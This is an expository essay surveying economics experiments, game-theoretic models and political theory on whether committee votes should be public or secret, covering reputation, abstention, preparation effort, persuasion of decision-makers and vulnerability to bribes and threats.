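In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) tested the theory on 282 participants in Rotterdam. Two-member committees could reject a project, for no points, or approve it and either gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member had a 2/3 probability of being able. Members each received a signal, discussed their signals in private and then voted. Approval required both votes. Four evaluators then estimated how likely each member was to be able, without learning whether the decision was right or how anyone had voted.

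The experiment had four versions. In two, members received the evaluators' average estimate, from 0 to 100, as additional points, so reputation mattered. In the other two, members earned only what the project paid. In one version of each pair, members could tell the evaluators how confident they were in the decision, on a five-step scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". In the other, the evaluators learned only the decision.

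When the signals conflicted, approving the project lost five points on average. The theory predicted that members with a reputation at stake would approve such projects a third of the time and that the others never would. But both groups approved them about equally often (p = 0.606). This result does not clearly refute the theory, because members without a reputation at stake may have preferred a gamble that lost only five points on average to the certain zero from rejection. Members who described themselves as more willing to take risks did approve such projects more often.

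When members' pay depended on their reputation with the evaluators, 71% of their statements afterwards were "very confident", compared with 28% when it did not. Evaluators partly discounted these statements. Saying "very confident" rather than expressing doubt raised a member's rating by about 22 points when reputation affected pay, compared with about 33 when it did not.

Whether this counts as a united front depends on the definition. Renes and Visser used a strict test: they looked for committees whose members discussed why they should appear united, and found only two. Many members asked each other whether to choose the same statement, which might have the same effect on outsiders even if nobody explained the purpose.

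The inflated statements still helped evaluators judge members' ability. When reputation was at stake, evaluators who saw the statements and the decision had about ten times as much information about ability as those who saw only the decision. Outsiders who see only the decision can therefore hardly tell good members from bad ones, which matters if they must decide whom to reappoint.

### From students to real committees

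Fehrler and Hughes used a laboratory because the records of real committees do not show which members were able, what they knew beforehand or which option they privately favoured. Real committees may also have changed their voting and debate rules when they became more or less open. In Zurich, the experimenters knew every member's signal and changed only what the observer could see, so publicity must have caused any differences in behaviour that were not due to chance.

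The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. The experimenters had low types be right only 55% of the time (σ = 0.55), barely better than guessing, so that the predictions for the rules would differ widely. If low types were right 80% of the time, the model would predict an overall error rate of 11.3% under secrecy and 15.0% under full publicity, a gap of less than four percentage points instead of more than eight. Real experts with poor information on a question can usually do better than guess. They may also care whether the medicine works or inflation falls, while the Zurich voters earned nothing from a correct decision itself.

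The samples are also smaller than they look. The 132 students were divided into only 14 separate pools, and because people in the same pool met repeatedly, their decisions are not independent. The Rotterdam experiment had a similar problem, and one of its findings changed when it was expanded. *Markets Assessing Decision Makers and Decision Makers Impressing Markets* (Renes and Visser, 2018) reported that committees approved more bad projects when they could not send statements, apparently to impress the evaluators. In 2023 the experimenters added a version in which members had neither statements to send nor a reputation to protect. When they compared all four versions, they no longer found this difference.

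In both laboratories, members whose individual votes stayed secret almost always told each other the truth about their signals. In Rotterdam, they misreported them less than 1% of the time, whether or not reputation affected their pay. The able students in Zurich began to mislead their colleagues when outsiders could credit each member separately for a vote. A statistician on a drug panel who has spotted an error in the trial data is in a similar position, because if she tells everyone before the vote, her own correct vote will no longer stand out.

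The students in both experiments were anonymous and of equal rank, so none of them faced the pressure that silenced Schlesinger, that of having to contradict a superior. A real committee may therefore share less in private than the students did, and gain less from secrecy.

Members of real committees also have to face each other again. A student in Zurich could learn after the vote that his partner had misled him, but the computer put him in a new group for the next round and he could not identify her. A central banker who had been misled would know whom to distrust at the next meeting. So able members are probably more likely to hold back what they know on a panel that meets once than on a committee whose members serve together for years.

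## When does a secret vote let members follow their own interests?

Unlike the students in Zurich, who had no personal reason to prefer either jar, members of real committees often have a personal interest in the outcome. A doctor on a drug panel may have worked for the manufacturer, and a central banker may come from a region where most households have large mortgages. Such a member can follow her own interest more safely if outsiders never learn how she voted. Mattozzi and Nakaguma built a model to work out when this danger outweighs the benefits of secrecy.

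In the model, a committee with an odd number of members, *n*, chooses between options A and B by simple majority, and a coin toss settles ties. A competent member knows which option is right, while an incompetent member knows only the prior probability that each option is right. Each member also has a bias towards A or B. Members know their own competence and bias but not their colleagues'. They vote at the same time and may abstain. Outsiders always find out later which option was right.

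### What a correct vote earns

A member's payoff has three parts:

φ*r* + α (if the decision is right) + γ (if the decision matches her bias)

Here *r* is outsiders' estimate of the probability that she is competent and voted correctly, and φ (phi) is the value she puts on that reputation. The value of a right decision is α (alpha), and the strength of her bias is γ (gamma). Making credit depend on a correct vote simplifies the mathematics, but Mattozzi and Nakaguma reach the same main results when *r* is just the estimated probability that she is competent.

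When votes are public, a member who abstains or votes wrongly earns no reputation. In the main version of the model, a secret committee publishes its vote count, so outsiders know how many members voted correctly but not which ones. If two of three members voted correctly, each of the three has a two-thirds chance of being one of them. All members therefore end up with the same reputation, and in a committee of *n* members, one more correct vote raises it by only 1/*n* of what the voter would have earned in public.

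Suppose a committee has three members, each competent with probability 1/2. The two options are equally likely to be right, and the two biases are equally common. Each member gets 10 points from a right decision (α = 10) and 3 points from being seen as certainly competent (φ = 3).

Suppose that competent members vote for the right option and incompetent ones vote for their bias. Half of all members vote correctly because they know the answer and another quarter by luck, so two thirds of correct votes come from competent members. A correct vote earns the voter 2 points if it is public, but if it is secret, she and each of her colleagues get 2/3 of a point.

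This difference matters to a competent member whose bias is against the right option. Each colleague votes correctly with probability 3/4, so the two of them split 3/8 of the time (2 × 3/4 × 1/4). Only then can she change the decision, gaining γ and losing 10 points. She will vote for the right option as long as

3/8 × (γ − 10) < the reward for a correct vote

In a public vote, where the reward is 2 points, a member votes honestly if her bias is worth less than 15.3 points. In a secret vote, where the reward is 2/3 of a point, the limit falls to 11.8 points. A member whose bias is worth 12.5 points would therefore vote for the right option in public and against it in secret.

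### Why an uninformed member may do better to abstain

An incompetent member cannot vote against the truth on purpose, but her vote can still lead to a worse decision. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes an election between the status quo and an alternative that may be expensive. Uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive, in which case the status quo is better. At least one voter knows the true cost, but nobody knows how many do.

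If all the uninformed voters support the status quo, one of them can change the result only when somebody else has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter would do that, and only if the alternative is cheap. So although the status quo is very probably better, an uninformed vote for it changes the result only when that vote is a mistake. If the uninformed voters all voted for the alternative instead, each would prefer to switch to the status quo. They do best to abstain and leave the decision to whoever knows the cost.

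Feddersen and Pesendorfer took the idea from auctions. The winning bidder for an oil lease learns from winning that everyone else thought it was worth less, so she has probably paid too much. They thought the same reasoning might explain why people who go to the polls leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment. Tiredness doesn't explain the gap well, because the amendment came first on the ballot.

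People seem to behave roughly this way. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) found that voters adjusted for the curse, though not completely, and that turnout and the quality of decisions were close to the predictions.

In a committee of three, abstaining helps only if two members do it together. Suppose one member is competent and two are not. If both incompetent members abstain, the competent one decides and the committee is always right. If both vote for their biases, they are both wrong a quarter of the time and outvote her, so the committee is right 75% of the time. If only one abstains, the other is wrong half the time and forces a tie. A coin toss then gives the wrong decision in half of those ties, so the committee is again right 75% of the time. With two or three competent members, the committee is right whatever the others do, and with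 none it can only guess.

### Three ways a committee can settle

Mattozzi and Nakaguma prove that every equilibrium they consider belongs to one of three classes. They leave out those in which everybody votes for the same option regardless. When the options and biases are evenly balanced, as in the example, each class contains exactly one equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Competent members | Incompetent members | Three-member committee right |
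|---|---|---|---|
| Fully competent | Vote for the right option | Abstain | 93.75% |
| Partially competent | Vote for the right option | Vote for their bias | 84.4% |
| Biased | Vote for their bias | Vote for their bias | 50% |

The fully competent committee errs only when all three members are incompetent, which happens one time in eight, and the coin then falls the wrong way:

1 − 1/2 × 1/8 = 0.9375

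In the partially competent equilibrium, each vote is correct with probability 3/4, so the majority is right with probability

(3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × 1/4 = 0.844

In the biased equilibrium, the votes contain no information about which option is right.

Whether incompetent members abstain depends on what they would gain by voting. If her incompetent colleagues abstain, an incompetent member who votes for her bias causes a wrong decision only when exactly one colleague is competent, her own bias is wrong, and the coin falls the wrong way. Each of these has probability 1/2, so her vote causes a wrong decision one time in eight, an expected loss of 1.25 points. Her vote also raises her preferred option's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth γ/4.

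She would also gain in reputation by voting. When only competent members vote, outsiders assume that anyone who votes correctly is competent, and being seen as competent is worth 3 points when votes are public and 1 point when they are secret. She would be right half the time, so her expected gain is 1.5 points in a public vote and 0.5 points in a secret one. The public gain exceeds the 1.25 points she would lose through worse decisions, so she votes even if she has no bias. When the vote is secret, she abstains as long as her bias is worth less than 3 points.

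### Where secrecy helps and where it harms

The same calculations give the limits for all three equilibria. The table includes a stricter kind of secrecy, in which outsiders see only the decision. Mattozzi and Nakaguma treat this case as an extension.

| What outsiders see | Fully competent equilibrium possible | Partially competent equilibrium possible | Biased equilibrium possible |
|---|---|---|---|
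| Each member's vote | Never | Bias up to 15.3 | Bias of 13 or more |
| Only the count | Bias up to 3 | Bias up to 11.8 | Bias of 11 or more |
| Only the decision | Bias up to 5.8 | Bias up to 11.1 | Bias of 10.75 or more |

If the bias is worth 2 points, a secret committee, which publishes only its vote count, can be right 93.75% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a public one. If the bias is worth 12.5 points, the secret committee is no better than a coin toss, while the public one is still right 84.4% of the time.

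The choice also makes no difference over wide ranges. Between 3 and 11 points, publishing the votes and publishing only the count both lead to 84.4%. Above 15.3 points, members follow their bias even in public. The limits for the biased equilibrium are all above 10 points, the value of a right decision, so secrecy leads competent members to follow their bias only if they care more about getting their way than about the committee getting it right.

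Secrecy's advantage at low bias is less reliable than its disadvantage at high bias. A secret committee with a small bias can also settle on the partially competent equilibrium, because an incompetent member gains nothing by abstaining alone. If the rules forbid abstention, incompetent members in the example vote for their bias whether votes are secret or public, so secrecy has no advantage.

Hiding the vote count as well as the individual votes makes abstention easier, because outsiders can then judge members only by whether the decision was right. This gives an incompetent member who wants a good reputation one more reason to leave the decision to colleagues who know the answer. When the count is published, the more she cares about her reputation, the less willing she is to abstain. But a committee that publishes only its decision is also the most likely to end up in the biased equilibrium.

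Competent members tend to prefer public voting because they keep all the credit for their correct votes, while incompetent members tend to prefer secrecy. Mattozzi and Nakaguma found conditions under which members prefer the rule that leads to worse decisions, so members cannot always be trusted to choose the rule themselves.

If members can talk in private before voting, competent members may keep the answer to themselves and vote correctly in order to stand out, as some of the able students did in Zurich. Under certain conditions, members are more likely to share what they know when votes are secret, but those who know the answer are more likely to vote for it when votes are public.

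### Larger committees

If a committee publishes its vote count, abstention eventually becomes harder to sustain as the committee grows. With the values in the example, incompetent members in a committee of five may all abstain if their bias is worth up to 3.5 points. In a committee of seven the limit is 0.6 points, and in a committee of nine they vote even if they have no bias. This happens because the chance that an incompetent member's vote does damage shrinks much faster with committee size than each member's share of the credit for a correct vote.

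A large committee needs abstention less, however, because the votes of incompetent members with different biases mostly cancel out. In the partially competent equilibrium, a committee of nine makes the right decision 95% of the time.

The biased equilibrium is a greater danger, since a committee in which everyone votes for their bias is right half the time, whatever its size. When only the count is published, this equilibrium becomes possible at 11 points in a committee of three and 10.2 points in a committee of 101. With public voting, the thresholds are 13 and 28.8 points. A competent member of the larger committee has an 8% chance of deciding the outcome, and voting correctly earns her 1.5 points in public but only about 0.015 in secret. So the case for public voting is stronger in a large assembly than in a small panel, provided that members' reputations depend on their own votes.

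The effect of committee size on abstention reverses when outsiders see only the decision and not the vote count. In the example, the largest bias at which incompetent members can all abstain then rises from 5.8 points in a committee of three to 7.7 in a committee of five, and it approaches 11.5 in very large committees.

### The experiment in Bologna

Mattozzi and Nakaguma tested the model on 216 students at the University of Bologna in November and December 2021. The students played 30 paid rounds in groups of three, and the groups changed every round. Each group guessed whether its colour was blue or yellow. Each student learned the right colour from a message half the time and otherwise learned nothing. Each student also had a "role", blue or yellow, which served as the bias.

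A correct group decision earned every member 10 points. A decision that matched a student's role earned that student 1 extra point in the low-bias versions and 14 in the high-bias versions. A correct vote earned 9 points in the "public" versions and 1 in the "secret" versions. Each student took part in only one of the four versions.

| Share of right decisions | Prediction | All rounds | Last five rounds |
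|---|---|---|---|
| High bias, public | 84.4% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| High bias, secret | 50% | 66.5% | 64.8% |
| Low bias, public | 84.4% | 84.3% | 76.9% |
| Low bias, secret | 93.75% or 84.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% |

When bias was high, the 11-point advantage of public voting was statistically clear and came, as the theory predicts, from students who knew the right colour but whose role was the other colour. Among these students, 79.3% voted correctly in public and 40.8% in secret. In the last five rounds, the figure for public voting reached 92.9%.

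The secret groups did better than expected because many students told the truth when the model predicted they would not. Telling the truth cost them very little. A student who expected everyone else to follow their roles would have gained 2 points on average by doing the same (1/2 × 4) but given up 1 point for a correct vote, for a net gain of 1 point, or one euro cent. A panel member with shares in a drug company has far more to gain from voting against the evidence, so secrecy may well do more harm in a real committee than it did in Bologna.

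Even a tiny reward for correct votes seems to matter. Mattozzi and Nakaguma had earlier run a similar experiment with 144 other students, in which a correct secret vote earned nothing. In that experiment, 21.9% of the informed students with a conflicting role voted correctly in secret, about half the rate when a correct vote earned one point. Mattozzi and Nakaguma suggest that the point may have nudged students to do the right thing for the group.

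When bias was low, secrecy changed how students voted but hardly changed how often their groups were right. Uninformed students abstained 50.4% of the time in secret and 21.6% of the time in public (p = 0.03). Groups that voted in secret were right 1.1 percentage points more often, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.52).

The arithmetic of abstention explains most of this. Two uninformed members have to abstain together to improve a decision, and if each does so half the time, they do it together only a quarter of the time. Universal abstention would raise accuracy by 9.4 points, so the observed rates should produce a gain of only about two:

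9.4 × (0.504² − 0.216²) = 1.9

The groups did not settle on one equilibrium either. Mattozzi and Nakaguma looked at low-bias groups with at least one uninformed member and one informed member who had a conflicting role. With secret voting, 40% of these groups voted exactly as in the fully competent equilibrium and 32% as in the partially competent one. With public voting, the figures were 15% and 45%. Some uninformed students voted against their own role, perhaps on a hunch about the colour.

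In the last five rounds, secret groups with a low bias did 12 points better than public groups, a statistically significant gap. The abstention rate under secrecy had risen only to 51%, which could account for a lead of about 2.5 points at most, even if nobody in the public groups abstained. The public groups also did worse in these rounds than they should have done with no abstentions at all. Each version had only about a hundred decisions, so much of the gap was probably luck in which groups contained informed members.

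The Bologna experiment used payments of 9 points and 1 point to represent publicity and secrecy, with no observers judging anyone's ability. Mattozzi and Nakaguma chose fixed payments partly because observers in earlier experiments, including the one in Zurich, had trouble judging ability correctly. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when correct votes earn more, but not whether publishing real votes would create such a reward.

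The experiment's payments also exaggerate the effect of secrecy in a group this small. In the model, hiding the votes of a three-member committee cuts the reward for a correct vote to a third, but the experiment cut it to a ninth. If the secret payment had been 3 points instead of 1, the theory would have predicted the partially competent equilibrium in all four versions, and so no difference between public and secret voting.

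### When members want to look unbiased

Outsiders in this model want to know only whether members are competent, and they are not biased against anyone. Some earlier models instead assume that members want to look unbiased. Gersbach and Hahn (2004), in *Voting Transparency, Conflicting Interests, and the Appointment of Central Bankers*, study central bankers who disagree about what policy should achieve and who hope for another term. They find that publishing votes helps because central bankers whose aims differ from the public's may vote in the public interest to keep their jobs, and the government can gradually replace those who do not.

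To replace biased members, the government needs to know who cast each vote. If a council of five publishes a 4–1 vote without names, and the single vote against clearly served a private interest, the government knows only that each member has a one-in-five chance of having cast it. Publishing names can also improve members' behaviour, but the two benefits partly conflict, because a biased member who votes in the public interest to keep her seat is harder to identify. In an earlier paper, *Voting Transparency and Conflicting Interests in Central Bank Councils*, Hahn and Gersbach (2001) found that central bankers gained nothing by disguising their aims, even though they risked losing their seats. Publishing votes was still worthwhile, but only because it helped the government choose better members. There is therefore firmer support for publishing votes to select better members than for publishing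 them to improve behaviour.

*Polarization and Publicity* (Stasavage, 2007) found that public voting leads biased members to act more in the public interest, although some of their information may be lost.

In these models, as in Mattozzi and Nakaguma's, a biased member who knows the right answer is more likely to vote for it in public. She is afraid of looking biased in these models and of looking incompetent in theirs. If outsiders care about competence, publicity also pushes members who don't know the answer to vote when they should abstain. Publicity does less harm if outsiders care only about bias, because a member can then admit that she doesn't know without damaging her reputation.

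Wanting to look unbiased can also distort votes. Mattozzi and Nakaguma mention several single-adviser models in which unbiased advisers ignore what they know and choose whatever makes them look impartial. For example, a doctor with no ties to a drug company might vote against its medicine, despite good evidence that it works, so that no one thinks the company paid her.

So it matters which fault outsiders are looking for and which one members are likely to have. Mattozzi and Nakaguma recommend public voting for bodies such as congressional committees, where ideology and self-interest are strong, and secret voting for experts and senior officials who decide technical questions. But technical experts can have strong interests too. A panel of scientists who all depend on one industry for research money may resemble a congressional committee more than a group of disinterested experts.

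Who the outsiders are also matters. Gersbach and Hahn warn that their case for publishing votes may reverse in a monetary union. If each national government decides whether to reappoint its own central banker, it may prefer one who puts the country's interests ahead of the union's, and it could use published votes to see which members do this.

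## What does secrecy cost in effort and in credibility?

The students in Zurich, Rotterdam and Bologna received their information without any effort, so those experiments could only measure how they used it. Members of real committees have to read the file first, and hiding their votes may change whether they do.

Suppose that a member of a drug panel is right 70% of the time if she spends a weekend on the trial data and 50% of the time, no better than guessing, if she doesn't. If she skips the reading while her colleagues do theirs, the panel's accuracy falls by 8.4 percentage points with three members, 5.3 with five and only 2.7 with nine. If a right decision is worth 100 points to each member and she values her free weekend at 4, she will read on a panel of five but not on a panel of nine. Her reading would have been worth about 25 points to the nine members together, but she weighs her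 weekend against only her own share of that benefit, which economists call free riding.

### Why public votes make members work

In *Information acquisition and transparency in committees*, Gersbach and Hahn (2011) study committee members who want to keep their seats. The committee serves two terms under a principal, who first chooses whether to publish every vote or only the decision. Members prepare, which takes effort, and then vote simultaneously by simple majority. For the same effort, able members are right more often than others. Each member knows his own ability, but the principal does not. After the first term, she learns which option was right and keeps a member only if he looks better than a random replacement.

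When votes are public, the person who decides which members stay on the committee keeps those who voted correctly. Under secret voting, the best she can do is keep everyone after a right decision and replace everyone after a wrong one, so preparation helps a member keep his seat only when his vote decides the outcome.

In one example, half the members are able, and a second term is worth 10 points to a member. Without preparation, able members are right 75% of the time and the others 55%. The effort needed to add 10 percentage points to a member's accuracy is equivalent to losing a quarter of a point, and the effort needed to add 20 is equivalent to losing a full point, because each further gain is harder than the last. When votes are public, members prepare enough to add 20 percentage points. In a secret committee of three, a member's vote decides the outcome only 40% of the time, so he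 adds 8, and in a secret committee of nine he adds 3.

| Committee | What outsiders see | Average member right | Committee right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three members | Each member's vote | 85% | 94% |
| Three members | Only the decision | 73% | 82% |
| Nine members | Each member's vote | 85% | 99% |
| Nine members | Only the decision | 68% | 88% |

Gersbach and Hahn prove that the principal always does better with public votes in the first term. In the second term nobody prepares, because there is no third term to work for, so her results depend only on which members she has kept. Public votes usually help in that term too. In the three-member example, they raise the share of able members from 50% to 55%, compared with 52% under secret votes.

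The exception arises when extra work makes the less able members almost as accurate as the able ones, so that the principal can no longer tell them apart by their votes. In one of Gersbach and Hahn's examples, preparation helps the less able twice as much. With public votes, both kinds of member are right about 83% of the time. With secret votes, able members are right 80% of the time and the others 69%, so a right decision is at least weak evidence that the members are able. A secret committee of three is therefore more accurate in the second term, but only by about 0.4 percentage points, after being 9 points less accurate in the first. The exception disappears if members don't know their own ability.

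Members have good reason to dislike public votes, because they have to work harder and lose the protection of the group. A large secret committee is nearly always right, so its members nearly always keep their seats, including those who voted wrongly. In the committee of nine above, 88% of members keep their seats when votes are secret and 85% when they are public. In the committee of three, public voting slightly improves a member's chance of staying, but the burden of extra preparation outweighs this benefit. Gersbach and Hahn suggest that members' dislike of public votes explains why many monetary policy committees became more transparent only under outside pressure.

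Gersbach and Hahn's model leaves out the harm that public voting does in Levy's and Prat's models. Its two options are equally likely to be right, so a member always looks best by voting as his evidence suggests. The model also mostly leaves out private discussion, which Gersbach and Hahn expect to be more honest when votes are secret. They recommend public voting for standing expert committees that face varied tasks, where preparation matters most. They think secrecy may suit juries and academic hiring committees, where ability matters more.

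If no one ever learns which decision was right, the case for public voting gets stronger in this model, although it gets weaker in Levy's. A principal who sees only the decision then learns nothing about her committee members, so they have no reason to prepare. If she also sees the votes, she can at least keep the members who voted with the majority, since the majority is more likely to be right.

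### Colleagues as an audience

Colleagues may notice who has prepared even if the public cannot. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees as Active Audiences*, add this possibility to their earlier model, in which members do not know their own ability and nobody learns which option was right. Members prepare, tell each other what they found, and vote. Agreement is again a sign of ability, so members think better of a colleague whose finding matches their own.

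In a numerical example, two committee members are each equally likely to be able or less able. If they cared only about the project, they would prepare enough to be right 71% of the time on average, although 77% would be best for the two together. At 71% accuracy, agreement between them raises the probability that a member is able from 50% to 52.5%, and disagreement lowers it to 46%. In a very large committee, the majority's finding is almost certainly correct, so colleagues can judge each member against it. The probability that a member is able then becomes 55% if the member agrees with the majority and 38% if not.

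The same example gives the reward for better preparation, here measured as the expected gain in reputation, on a scale from 0 to 100, from being right ten percentage points more often:

| Audience | Two members | Very large committee |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues, who hear each member's finding | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Outsiders, who see only the decision | 0.07 | 0 |

A larger committee weakens one motive to prepare and strengthens another. The rewards are small, so they matter only to members who care a lot about their colleagues' opinion.

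How hard a member works also depends on how hard she expects her colleagues to work. If members care only about the decision, she works harder to make up for a colleague she expects to be lazy, but if they care about their reputations, she works less, because disagreeing with someone who hasn't read the file won't embarrass her. The same committee could therefore settle into working hard or doing little.

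Members of a committee that hides its votes from the public may still make much of the effort they would make if votes were public, provided they have to explain their findings to each other. In Swank and Visser's model, the discussion exposes a badly prepared member, and the vote reveals nothing more about who prepared. Members who voted by post without meeting would lose this incentive to prepare.

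Wanting to impress colleagues can distort the discussion, however. Suppose members of a very large committee are right 71% of the time, and everyone initially thinks one option is more than 71% likely to be correct. A member whose finding points the other way will look better if she reports what everyone expected. In a two-member committee, this starts at a lower initial probability. A very strong concern for reputation can also make members prepare more than the decision is worth, and some may prefer to leave.

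### Is a secretive committee believed?

An advisory committee has to persuade a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. In *Persuasion and transparency*, Gradwohl and Feddersen (2018) study committees whose members share the same aims, which differ from the decision-maker's. They find that letting her see each member's vote leaves her with no useful information unless her aims are close to theirs.

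Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* illustrates this with a city manager who will build a solar plant only if she is at least 75% sure it will be cost-effective. Her expert advisers would build it at 50%. Suppose there are eleven experts, the plant is initially as likely to be cost-effective as not, and each expert has a signal that is right 60% of the time. They vote simultaneously without talking first.

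If the experts voted honestly and the manager saw the votes, a 6–5 vote in favour would leave her 60% sure and a 7–4 vote 77% sure. She would therefore build only with at least seven votes in favour. An expert whose signal is unfavourable reasons that her vote matters only if six of the other ten are in favour. In that case there are six favourable signals and five unfavourable ones, including her own, so the plant is probably a good idea and she votes for it. All the experts reason the same way and vote yes whatever their signals. The manager knows this, so she ignores the votes and doesn't build.

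Now suppose the committee publishes only a recommendation. It recommends whatever most of the signals favour, because that is what the experts want. With eleven experts, the recommendation is right 75.3% of the time, which is just enough to convince the manager but barely better for her than having no advice. With nine experts it would be right 73.3% of the time, and she would ignore it. The manager therefore believes a secretive committee only if its members are numerous or accurate enough. Even then, she cannot tell a 6–5 vote from an 11–0 vote, so she builds in some cases where she would have refused had she seen the votes.

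Visible votes work better than secret ones when the manager and the experts have very similar aims. A manager who needed to be only 55% sure would build after a 6–5 vote, as the experts would want. The experts could therefore vote honestly, and she would also learn the margin. Gradwohl and Feddersen also found that visible votes help if members can prove what they know, for example by releasing test results.

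A second decision-maker can make visible votes informative even when aims differ widely. In *Decentralized Advice*, another city's manager will build a plant if she is just 25% sure that it will be cost-effective. With honest votes from eleven experts, she builds if at least five are in favour. An expert's vote can now sway the cautious manager if six of the other ten are in favour, or the keen one if four are. For an expert who cares equally about both cities, these two cases balance, so her own signal is the best guide and she votes honestly. Both managers then learn everything the experts know.

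The experts in this example would still rather publish only a recommendation, because both managers would then do exactly what the experts want. The managers would therefore have to insist on seeing the votes. Even that would fail if the experts could confer privately first, because they could agree on how to vote. It would also fail if the experts voted in turn, because later voters would know which manager they could still influence.

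### The vote as a trust

Mill recognised free riding. He thought a man's own share of the public interest is not usually enough to make him do his duty without some outside inducement. In his view, a voter has no more right to follow his personal wishes than a juryman has, and he wrongs the public if he does not vote "honestly and carefully". Mill assumed that people have both private and public reasons for preferring a candidate and would be ashamed to admit some of the private ones, so a voter who must account for his vote will at least avoid what he cannot decently defend. He thought this worked even if the people watching were poor judges, because anyone who expects criticism has to be sure of his reasons.

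Bentham preferred secret voting in elections but generally open voting in assemblies. This makes sense if an election is meant to record what people want for themselves, while a representative's private wishes endanger the people he represents. Brennan and Pettit (1990), in *Unveiling the Vote*, place Bentham in the tradition that wants a vote to express the voter's own preferences, and Mill in the one that wants it to express a judgement about the public good. Mill conceded that earlier promoters of the secret ballot had not regarded the vote as a private right, but he feared that secrecy would teach voters to see it as one.

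Brennan and Pettit reply that in a large electorate, secret voting does not reliably record preferences either. They assume that people mostly want economic gain and social acceptance. In their example, a middle-class American choosing between George Bush and Michael Dukakis in 1988 would be $12,000 better off under Bush. He has at best a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election, so voting for Bush is worth at most one dollar to him. If his friends admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them truthfully that he voted for Dukakis may well be worth more. Since the wish for approval influences voters anyway, Brennan and Pettit want to use it by making votes open. People who vote openly will want to vote in a way they can defend to others, and such a defence has to appeal to interests that others share. The argument depends on open voting not leading to bribery or intimidation, which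 they think many modern societies could prevent.

The political theorist Bernard Manin objects that the public would not really be watching open votes, because people would look up their friends, relatives and neighbours rather than random strangers among millions. *Against the secret ballot*, a later defence of a modified form of open voting, treats shame as both the source of that system's democratic promise and a new problem the system creates.

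Both the argument and the objection change in a small committee. The public can watch how members vote, since a journalist can easily read nine names. But a member of a three-person panel whose vote is pivotal 42% of the time, and who has $12,000 at stake, gains about $5,000 on average by voting for her own interest, compared with one dollar in the election, so social approval has to outweigh a much larger private gain. This makes Mill's worry about selfish votes more serious in a committee than in the elections he was writing about.

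Gersbach and Hahn's model supports Mill's view that publicity makes members vote more carefully, and Mattozzi and Nakaguma's supports his view that it makes biased members vote more honestly. There is much less support for his claim that publicity helps even when the audience judges badly. In Levy's model, outsiders lead uninformed members to vote for the unlikely option even though the outsiders reason correctly, and it is hard to see why worse judges would do less damage. Brennan and Pettit want to encourage members to cast the vote that is easiest to defend, but that may also be the popular one.

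None of these accounts of motive describes the solar experts. They have no private interest to be ashamed of and no reputation to protect, and they want plants built only where they are likely to be profitable. Yet publishing their votes makes their advice to a single cautious manager worthless. Mill's argument applies to them only weakly, because the manager holds the power over other people.

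## Does secrecy protect members from bribes, threats and blame?

Mill accepted secret ballots where public voting would make voters answer to a powerful person with worse aims than their own. For a committee, that person might be a property developer who needs planning permission, or a defendant who knows where the jurors live. Anyone who wants to reward or punish members for their votes has to know how they voted, so secret voting should reduce such people's influence. How much it does so depends on what they can still see, and whether that is good depends on how well the members would decide if left alone.

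### How to buy a committee for five cents

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a committee can be far cheaper to bribe than any one of its members would be alone, if the briber can pay more for a decisive vote than for other votes.

Suppose five members vote by simple majority on a bill that would cost each of them $10. Left alone, they would reject it. A briber promises each member $10.01 for a yes vote that turns out to be pivotal, and one cent for any other yes vote. Each member then faces these possibilities:

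| Yes votes among the other four | His result if he votes yes | His result if he votes no |
|---|---|---|
| None or one (the bill fails either way) | +$0.01 | $0 |
| Two (his vote decides) | −$10 + $10.01 = +$0.01 | $0 |
| Three or four (the bill passes either way) | −$10 + $0.01 = −$9.99 | −$10 |

Voting yes leaves each member a cent better off no matter how the others vote, so all five vote yes. At 5–0 no single vote changes the outcome, and the briber therefore owes five cents in total for a bill that costs the members $50.

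A member deciding alone would have demanded more than $10. On a committee, he loses the $10 if his colleagues pass the bill, and the briber doesn't have to compensate him for a loss he cannot prevent. The members could agree beforehand to vote no, but each would gain a cent by breaking the agreement, so it holds only if they can punish whoever breaks it.

The scheme also needs members to trust the briber to pay. If two of them voted no anyway, she would owe the other three $30.03, and no court would make her pay it. The 2004 version of *Bribing Voters* suggests that a large company facing one legislature after another might keep such promises to protect its reputation. It also notes that a second active briber would keep the price from falling to almost nothing.

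A briber can use a simpler offer, a flat sum for each yes vote, pivotal or not. To be sure of winning whatever members expect of each other, she must pay three of them more than $10 each, or about $30 in total. But a member who thinks each colleague is equally likely to vote either way expects to be pivotal only 37.5% of the time, so $3.76 is enough to buy his vote. If he believes the others have already sold theirs, he will accept almost nothing. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony about the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's jury tampering suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the rest.

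### What a briber can do when votes are secret

If outsiders see only the decision, the briber cannot tell who voted yes or whether any vote was pivotal, so she can only promise to pay members if the bill passes. A member offered $9 would still be a dollar worse off if it passed, so he votes no. Persuading him that his colleagues have been bribed no longer lowers his price, because he gets the money if the bill passes even if he votes against it. The briber has to offer three members slightly more than $10 each, so passing the bill costs her slightly more than $30 instead of five cents.

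Secrecy therefore makes bribery more expensive but does not prevent it. A briber who stood to gain $40 from the bill would still pay to get it passed, although the members would lose $50 between them. Dal Bó found that if the committee publishes its vote count, the briber can again get unanimous approval for almost nothing by making complicated offers tied to the count. But members have to know what she has offered the others, so she might need to advertise her bribes.

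The same reasoning applies to threats. If an outsider can see the votes and threatens to take $1 from everyone who votes no, a member who expects his colleagues to give in will give in too, because resisting would cost him a dollar without stopping the bill. An outsider who sees only the decision can at most threaten to take $1 from every member if the bill fails. A member would rather risk losing a dollar than help pass a bill that costs him ten.

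A secret ballot doesn't protect members from bribes, threats or blame when the decision reveals how they voted. If a jury must be unanimous, a defendant who is found guilty knows that every juror voted to convict him. American courts have dealt with this by hiding the jurors' names. Name-Correa and Yildirim trace the practice to the 1977 trial of Barnes, the leader of a large drug-trafficking network.

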